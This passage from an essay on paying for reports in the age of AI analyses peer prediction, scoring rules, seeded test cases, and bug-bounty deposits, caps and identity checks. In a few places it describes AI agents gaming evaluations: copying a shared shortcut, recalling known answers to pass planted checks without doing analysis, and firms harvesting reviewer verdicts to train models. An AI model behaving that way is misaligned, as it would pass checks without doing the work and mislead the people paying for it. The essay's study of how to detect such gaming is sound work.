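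The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A payer needs the method least in mathematics, because answers can often be checked. The experiment also used 2024 models and mostly tested lies that the researchers had requested. These lies differ from an error that every copy of a model makes without being told to lie, because each copy's error then helps to predict the others'.

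### Subtracting what the payer's own model would say

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) deals with shared shortcuts by having the payer use the shortcut too. It studies people paid to label online comments or choose between two AI answers, some of whom might secretly paste in a chatbot's response. The payer asks a chatbot the same questions, groups the tasks by its answers, and calculates correlated agreement separately within each group. Workers who just copy a similar chatbot then agree about as often across different tasks as on the same one, so they score close to zero.

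The researchers took labels from human workers and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured the chance that a genuine worker would outscore a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Ordinary correlated agreement | Adjusted for the payer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.85 |
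| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Choosing between AI answers | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made a large difference only in the last task. In the worst tenth of trials on that task, the ordinary method scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheats above genuine workers. The adjusted method scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth.

These results depend on the payer using the same model as the cheats, because a different model often left much of the cheats' agreement in place. A payer who doesn't know which model the cheats use can repeat the calculation with several models and keep each worker's lowest score. The method also doesn't cover a worker who does the task and then strategically mixes in the chatbot's answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that it could reward the wrong agreement once models become much better than people at the task.

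A payer who hires AI agents could adapt this by asking the same model for a quick answer based only on the supplier's name and the length of its accounts. Agents would then earn nothing for agreement that the quick answer explains, so those using the page-count shortcut would score zero. This would need testing, and it couldn't remove mistakes that all the copies make after reading the accounts carefully.

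### Holding payment until the outcome is known

If the truth will eventually come out, the payer can wait for it before paying, so a hundred copies of an agent that agree on a wrong forecast all lose money. The payer still needs a proper scoring rule, because some reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent believes a supplier has a 30% chance of failing. The table shows its average payment if the payer starts from $100 and deducts $100 times either the squared error or the absolute error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0.

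| Forecast filed | Squared error | Plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70 | $70 |
| 30% | $79 | $58 |
| 60% | $70 | $46 |

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the honest forecast earns the most. Under plain error, the agent does best by claiming that failure is impossible.

Even a proper rule can pay an agent well for doing no work. If 10% of suppliers fail, an agent that reports a 10% risk for every one averages $91 under the squared rule. An examination that sorted the suppliers into two equal groups, with risks of 2% and 18%, would raise the average payment by only 64 cents. The payer can fix this by paying only for improvement over the 10% forecast and multiplying the stakes. To cover a $20 examination, the payer would have to raise the stakes about 31-fold. An agent that reported a 2% risk for a supplier that then failed would owe $470, which the payer would have to collect from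 the agent's operator two years after the report.

Waiting for the outcome also fails when the payer acts on the forecast. If the firm drops every supplier rated above 15%, it never learns how those suppliers would have performed if it had kept them. It could instead base payment on earlier events, such as a missed delivery within three months, but these are proxies for the two-year outcome.

### Mixing in cases with known answers

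A payer can check some reports immediately by planting cases whose outcomes it already knows, as it might to test an auditor. The firm secretly mixes in old suppliers and bases the bonus on those alone. Suppose a tenth of the cases are planted, half of them suppliers that failed, and the agent gains $600 for a correct answer on a planted case and loses $600 for a wrong one. With the earlier probabilities, an agent that examines every supplier is right 70% of the time and earns an average of $24 per report, enough to cover a $20 examination. An agent that always files "high risk" earns nothing on average, however many copies agree with it.

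Using peer prediction to score the other 90% of reports may not reduce the number of checks needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proved this for a range of peer-prediction mechanisms. With checks against known truth alone, a certain number of checks makes honesty each reporter's best choice, whatever the others do. With peer prediction added, it takes at least that many to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Peer payments give reporters another reason to coordinate on an uninformative answer, and the checks have to outweigh it.

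Peer prediction can still be worthwhile when establishing the right answers is very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that hiring an expert to do this can cost much more than collecting several ordinary reports. It rates peer-prediction mechanisms by comparing them with spot checks, on a scale from 0 (no better than paying at random) to 1 (as good as knowing the answer to every task).

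AI agents also make seeding harder, because an agent may remember a famous bankruptcy from its training data or find it by searching, then answer correctly without any analysis. Recent cases that never became public are safer than old ones with the names changed. The seeded cases need to cover the full range of real ones, since CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among its planted bugs. A payer can seed only questions that have an answer, which rules out pure matters of taste.

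A payer can test peer prediction on seeded cases before relying on it. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert model by its performance on a small set of tasks with known answers. If the peer scores don't favour correct reports on those tasks, the payer shouldn't use the scores to pay for the other reports.

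## Choosing the price, deposits and limits on who may file

Audits, demonstrations and planted cases all deal with reports that have already arrived. A payer can also influence which reports it receives by changing the price, asking filers to put money at risk, or limiting who may file and how often.

When drafting is cheap, the size of the bounty alone can't separate careful filers from careless ones. Suppose a careful hunter spends $200 on each report and is right 80% of the time, while a careless operator spends $1 and is right 5% of the time. The careful hunter needs a bounty of at least $250 to break even, but the careless operator profits from any bounty above $20. Lowering the bounty would therefore drive away the careful hunter well before it stopped the careless operator.

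### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit separates the two because it costs more to people who are often wrong. In the simplest version, the filer puts down D dollars with each report, gets them back if the payer accepts it, and loses them otherwise. With an acceptance chance of p, a bounty of B and a drafting cost of c, each report earns on average

pB − c − (1 − p)D.

Filing therefore stops being profitable once

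D > (pB − c)/(1 − p).

For the careless operator and a $500 bounty, the right-hand side is $24/0.95, or just over $25. The table shows the effect of rounding up to $26.

| Result per report | No deposit | $26 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Careless operator, on average | +$24 | −$0.70 |
| Careful hunter, on average | +$200 | +$194.80 |
| Careful hunter whose true report the payer wrongly rejects | −$200 | −$226 |

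The careful hunter gives up about $5 a report. A wrongly rejected hunter loses $26 on top of $200 of work and the $500 the report should have earned. The extra loss is fairly small, but being fined for a correct report could easily put someone off filing again.

The deposit also gives operators a reason to check their drafts. If five of an operator's 100 drafts are true, a $26 deposit makes checking every draft worthwhile as long as each check costs less than $24. If a check costs $50, the operator files nothing, so the payer avoids the 95 false reports but also misses the five true ones.

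A payer should set the deposit according to the least promising report it would still want to receive. If a correct report is worth ten hours of review after paying the bounty, and every report takes an hour to review, then reports with less than a 10% chance of being correct aren't worth having. The deposit needed to keep them out is about $54 for a $500 bounty, but $1,110 for a $10,000 bounty, which few strangers would risk.

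### Deposits in practice

Cantina, a platform where people look for flaws in blockchain software, was using deposits by June 2026. Each programme decides whether to require one, and Cantina gives $10 and $100 as examples. Cantina refunds the deposit if the report is valid or is rejected for ordinary reasons, and keeps it only if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated".

Taking deposits only for false reports that reviewers classify as low-effort is fairer to honest hunters, but it weakens the deterrent. If only a share f of false reports lose their deposits, the required deposit is 1/f times as large. At a $500 bounty, a $100 deposit deters the careless operator only if reviewers classify at least a quarter of its false reports as low-effort. A $10 deposit can't deter it, because the operator would lose at most $9.50 on average, less than the $24 it expects to gain.

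The wording also leaves unclear what happens to a valid report that an agent wrote. If hunters think they might lose money for using AI, they have a reason to hide it. Under an older version of the rule, in Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, hunters also lost the deposit for deliberately exaggerating severity. The current examples omit exaggeration, although Cantina still lists discouraging it among its aims. Cantina required no deposit for its own bounty, which offered up to $5,000.

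According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, the platform takes a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, with every bounty report. The amount is close to the one in the worked example only by coincidence. At a $10,000 bounty, a $25 deposit deters only filers whose chance of acceptance is below about 0.26%, even if every rejected report loses its deposit.

Under Sherlock's *Platform Rules*, a hunter loses the deposit for reporting a bug that was already public or that a previous audit had reported. That is reasonable when the hunter could have looked the bug up, but applying the same rule to duplicates of private reports would be unfair, because hunters can't search for those.

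The payer also has to decide who keeps the lost deposits. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), LWN's account of Stenberg's talk, suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each real bug, and said this "might be a cash cow". If a report cost $1 to draft, filing it would be profitable only if its chance of acceptance were above 55%. But a payer who makes money from bad reports also gains by rejecting good ones, so the money should go to someone who has no say in the verdict, such as a charity.

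In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that the curl project would bill people for wasting its time if it could, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). By July, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he had decided against charging. He accepted that a refundable fee would probably slow bad reporters down, but thought it a hostile way for an open-source project to treat people. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money, and he didn't want to manage it.

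His objection is strongest when a project offers no bounty, because a reporter would be risking money to help it. A company offering $10,000 for a critical flaw can more reasonably ask for a deposit, but it still needs another way for people who can't easily pay online to file reports.

### Caps and the cost of a second account

A cap limits how many reports someone can file but doesn't take any money from them. Under the rules GitHub (2026) announced in July, people without a sufficient record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they establish one. At a $500 bounty, the careless operator could expect to make at most $96 from a new account.

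Caps encourage checking too, because each place becomes valuable. An operator with plenty of drafts and four places to fill could send four at random, or check drafts until it finds four true ones. Finding each true draft takes 20 checks on average, so checking is more profitable if it costs less than about $23 a draft.

But an operator that can open 50 accounts has 200 places, so the cap hardly limits it. Immunefi, another blockchain bounty platform, prohibits multiple accounts in its *Rules*. If a hunter opens extra accounts to evade its limits, Immunefi bans all of them, though it first has to discover that they belong to the same person.

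Immunefi limits a new account to one report every 24 hours until one of them earns a payment. Oyama and colleagues date this cap to October 2025. An operator that is right 5% of the time should take about 20 days on average to get past it. In spring 2026, curl received roughly one report a day in total, so a single capped account could fill a small project's queue.

Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* sets a limit of five open reports at a time and exempts accounts with a good record. Tying the limit to open reports stops people from filing faster than reviewers can work. But a valid report still counts toward the limit while it waits in the triaged state, and a rejected one stops counting immediately. When reviewers reject junk quickly, the person who sent it can therefore file again sooner than someone whose good reports are waiting for the customer.

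Bugcrowd had found people rotating accounts and using several at once to get round its rules. In May 2026, it began requiring proof of identity from anyone filing to its managed bounties, where it reviews reports for the customer. It left other programmes open to unverified accounts so that newcomers could gain experience. Identity checks make caps and bans much harder to evade, but they exclude honest researchers who need anonymity or live somewhere the checks don't cover.

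### Limits based on a filer's record

Platforms often relax their limits for people whose earlier reports were valid. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* defines a hunter's "signal" as the share of their high- and medium-severity reports that judges found valid. This share determines how many reports the hunter may file in each of Code4rena's contests, where many people examine the same code.

| Signal | Reports allowed | Reports allowed with verified identity and tax details |
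|---|---|---|
| No record, or below 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 2 | 10 |
| 40% or more | 10 | No limit |

These standards are demanding. The average reporter to curl in spring 2026 had about 15% of their reports confirmed, which would put them in the lowest group. The comparison is loose, though, because Code4rena counts only the more serious claims.

Code4rena calculates a signal after three such reports, so the first signal depends heavily on luck. Someone who is right 5% of the time has a 14% chance of at least one success in three, which would give a signal of 33% or more, while someone who is right 40% of the time has a 22% chance of failing all three. To avoid penalising experienced newcomers, Code4rena lets hunters ranked in the top 50 on some rival platforms apply for higher limits in their first three contests.

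The signal also doesn't penalize hunters for exaggerating severity. Code4rena excludes reports that judges downgrade to low severity, with the stated aim of discouraging exaggeration, but this means those reports can't lower the score. If a hunter with four valid reports out of ten then files 20 minor flaws as serious ones, the signal stays at 40%, whereas counting the downgraded reports as failures would reduce it to 13%. Code4rena expects to change this rule.

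Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria* describes a system that withheld payment instead of limiting reports. Hunters were paid for contest findings only if they had at least two valid findings over the account's lifetime and at least 20% of their findings submitted since 1 July 2023 were valid. Those who didn't meet the criteria received the money later if they came to meet them. The rule replaced a cash penalty for invalid findings, at a time when Sherlock was receiving hundreds of invalid findings per contest. Sherlock has since replaced the contests with its Audit Engine programme, so the rule may no longer have much effect.

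Sherlock's percentage condition stops someone from filing endless guesses from one account, and its minimum of two stops someone from making one guess from each of many accounts and collecting on the lucky ones.

Even so, people can use a good record to file bad reports. A hunter with ten valid findings out of ten could add about 53 guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, before the share of valid reports fell to 20%. With a $500 bounty and $1 drafts, those guesses would net about $1,270. Counting only the latest 20 reports would limit the hunter to about 16 guesses.

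Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 vulnerability reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its team could handle, according to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The team began to require a HackerOne Signal of at least 1.0, a score based on the quality of someone's past reports. At first, newcomers could still file a few reports. From 19 February 2026, people without a score could no longer file through HackerOne and had to contact the security team on Slack.

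The Slack route matters because a first-time reporter may have found something serious. It also makes newcomers talk to a person before sending a long report, which is a much bigger nuisance for someone with a hundred findings than for someone with one. Node.js did not say how many valid reports it received before or after the change.

### Declarations, bans and public shaming

curl tried to deter bad reports before it gave up paying for them. On 6 May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone filing through HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI, and that those who had could expect follow-up questions to prove that a thinking person was involved. He would also immediately ban anyone whose report the team considered slop.

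According to Brockmeier, people answered the AI question honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI. They had an incentive to lie, since denying it let them avoid extra questions. The question might have worked better if the answer had not affected how curl treated the report, though it would then only have provided information.

Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the reports. It probably had the most effect on people filing under a name they cared about, and little on people with disposable accounts.

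Bugcrowd strengthened its penalties in March 2026. It permanently bans accounts for "submission farming", its term for sending large numbers of poor reports in the hope that some pay. The owner of an account with ten invalid reports has to prove their identity. Ten invalid reports in a row lead to a review, and possibly a 30-day suspension if the owner submitted automated findings without checking them.

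Ten consecutive failed reports are decent evidence of carelessness. Someone who is right 40% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of failing with all of their first ten reports, compared with 60% for someone who is right 5% of the time. Counting ten failures in total is less fair, since any busy bug hunter will eventually reach that number. Bugcrowd reasonably requires only an identity check at that point.

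Bugcrowd also traced some of the bad reports to security firms that seemed to be using its reviewers to train AI. The firms sent sparse reports from several accounts and used the verdicts to teach their models what counts as valid. Even a rejection is useful to such a firm, so ending the bounty wouldn't stop it. If each verdict is worth $5 to the firm, the deposit needed in the earlier example rises from about $25 to $31. Withholding verdicts from new accounts would also deter these firms, but honest beginners need the verdicts to improve.

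A payer can even shut out an entire source of reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports from the bounty platform huntr.com. Most of the reports it received from all sources now involved AI, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy. The platform's bounties had encouraged people to report flaws in Apache's software, and Apache had to review the reports.

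### Getting hunters to check as much as they should

In 2016, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled how much a hunter chooses to validate findings before filing them. A hunter who considers only their own income validates too little, because the reviewing time that validation saves benefits the organisation. The researchers compared existing ways to correct this and proposed a new one, meant to let each hunter validate as much as is best for them.

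That flexibility might help when hunters face different costs. Suppose two hunters each have 20 true drafts and 80 false ones. Identifying a false draft costs one hunter $10 and the other $80, because the second works on equipment that is slow to set up. Each false report costs the payer $50 to review. The payer could require at least half of each hunter's reports to be valid, or charge $50 for every invalid report.

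| | At least half must be valid | $50 charge per invalid report |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checker discards | 60 drafts, for $600 | 80 drafts, for $800 |
| Slow checker discards | 60 drafts, for $4,800 | None |
| Payer reviews | 40 false reports, for $2,000 | 80 false reports, for $4,000 |
| Total cost of checking and review | $7,400 | $4,800 |

The charge leads to twice as many false reports but less wasted money overall, because each hunter checks only when checking costs less than review. The slow checker pays $4,000 in charges, which covers the payer's review costs.

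That arrangement is good for a company that can use the money to hire reviewers, but it would be bad for curl, because no payment would give its maintainers more time. A volunteer project should usually limit the number of bad reports directly, even if this makes some hunters do expensive checks.

### Barriers that attackers never face

The 2016 model leaves out attackers who look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits, caps and identity checks, like proof requirements, apply only to honest researchers.

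The model combines all these barriers into a single cost of taking part. Researchers who accept that cost compete with ten attackers to find each severe flaw first, and each searcher's chance of success depends on their effort relative to their rivals'.

The table shows how the main example changes when that cost rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750 in the model's units. Some figures are calculated from the published results.

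| | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Each researcher's chance of being first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Total effort by researchers | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Attackers' chance of being first | 58% | 81% |

With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher searches harder and succeeds more often. But the researchers' combined effort has fallen by 60%, and attackers now win most of the races they used to lose.

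Before counting the cost of review, the barrier leaves the software maker worse off by 1.177 units. Let β be the cost of reviewing the reports that one unit of search effort generates. Total effort has fallen by about 5.575 units, so the barrier saves 5.575β in review. It therefore helps only if

β > 1.177/5.575 ≈ 0.211.

A payer can't look up its β, because nobody records units of search effort. The threshold also depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 0.118 if a breach costs a third as much and rises to 0.849 if it costs about three times as much, though at that higher cost the barrier drives out every researcher. If attackers gain less from each flaw, so that they win between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold lies between 0.03 and 0.20.

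Researchers and attackers may also compete for the same flaw less often than in the model. Oyama and colleagues cite RAND data in which a second party had also found under 1% of flaws after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years. If the two groups mostly find different flaws, losing researchers gives attackers less of an advantage.

Oyama and colleagues admit that the model contains no low-quality reports, so it is better used to estimate how much a barrier must save to be worthwhile. At a β of 0.1, for example, the barrier saves 0.56 units on reviewing ordinary reports, so it would have to save another 0.62 units on low-quality ones to break even.

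Some barriers also do less harm than the model assumes, because they don't apply to everyone. Code4rena and Bugcrowd relax their limits for proven researchers, so the limits barely hinder the people most likely to find severe flaws. A deposit or identity check that applies to everyone is closer to the barrier in the model. If such a barrier drives good researchers away, then in the main example it would take about 13 reports to detect the fall in valid severe reports, but about 112 breaches to detect the rise in attacks.

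### Raising, lowering or ending the payment

A payer who has made filing harder could raise the bounty to keep good researchers. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's bounty programme, provides the best evidence on how researchers respond to a higher bounty. In July 2024, Google increased its rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200%, after about eleven years without a substantial change. The paper compares the bugs reported in the 18 months before the increase with those reported in the six months from July, counting only distinct bugs that Google had classified as vulnerabilities.

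The programme received about 13 more of these bugs a month, an increase of roughly 37%, but the statistical tests did not establish that the higher rewards caused this increase. The evidence of an effect was stronger for the most valuable bugs, which became more common. Some experienced researchers moved to more valuable targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined, although the total number of newcomers did not increase.

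This suggests that a payer can attract better work by paying more for severe findings. But the higher rewards may draw some of that work away from other companies' software. Google also has its own security engineers review reports and can reduce the reward for a poor one. Many projects lack the staff to do this.

The study ended in December 2024, before AI-written reports became common. The 37% figure covers only confirmed bugs, so it doesn't show how many bad reports the higher rewards attracted. If each draft costs $1, doubling a $500 bounty would raise the careless operator's average profit from $24 to $49 per report, and the deposit needed to remove that profit would rise from about $25 to $52.

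A general increase is also expensive, because the payer spends more on reports it would have received anyway. Google received about 35 confirmed bugs a month before the change and 48 after it. If the average reward had doubled, each of the 13 extra bugs would have cost about 4.7 times the old reward. That could still be worth paying for a flaw that would otherwise lead to a serious breach.

Paying more only to proven researchers avoids some of this expense. Since 27 July 2026, GitHub has had separate prices for reports from the public and from an invited group.

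| Severity | Public | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. These criteria ignore failed reports, so someone who is right 5% of the time would collect seven low findings after about 140 reports. GitHub depends on its cap for unproven filers to stop people from qualifying that way. A newcomer's early successes are also worth more than the public rate, because each one brings them closer to the invited group's higher rates.

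Lowering everyone's payment is harder to justify. Oyama and colleagues quote Stenberg's concern that a smaller reward would put off some professional and highly skilled researchers. They also cite a study of HackerOne by Sridhar and Ng, which found that bounty size typically had little effect on the number of reports. If that still holds, a modest cut would save money and do little harm, but it would also do little to shorten the queue.

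Ending payment is a better option for a project whose reviewers have no time to spare, particularly if people gain a reputation by finding flaws in its software. curl kept receiving good reports without a bounty, although the timing makes it hard to say whether removing the money got rid of the bad ones. Node.js has also stopped paying, but its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes this to the loss of its outside funder, not to bad reports. The project still accepts reports through HackerOne.

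A little-known company can't offer researchers much prestige, so it would do better to keep paying well for severe flaws, cap how many reports each newcomer may file, and take a refundable deposit from anyone who wants to file more. A newcomer with one real finding could then report it without risking any money.
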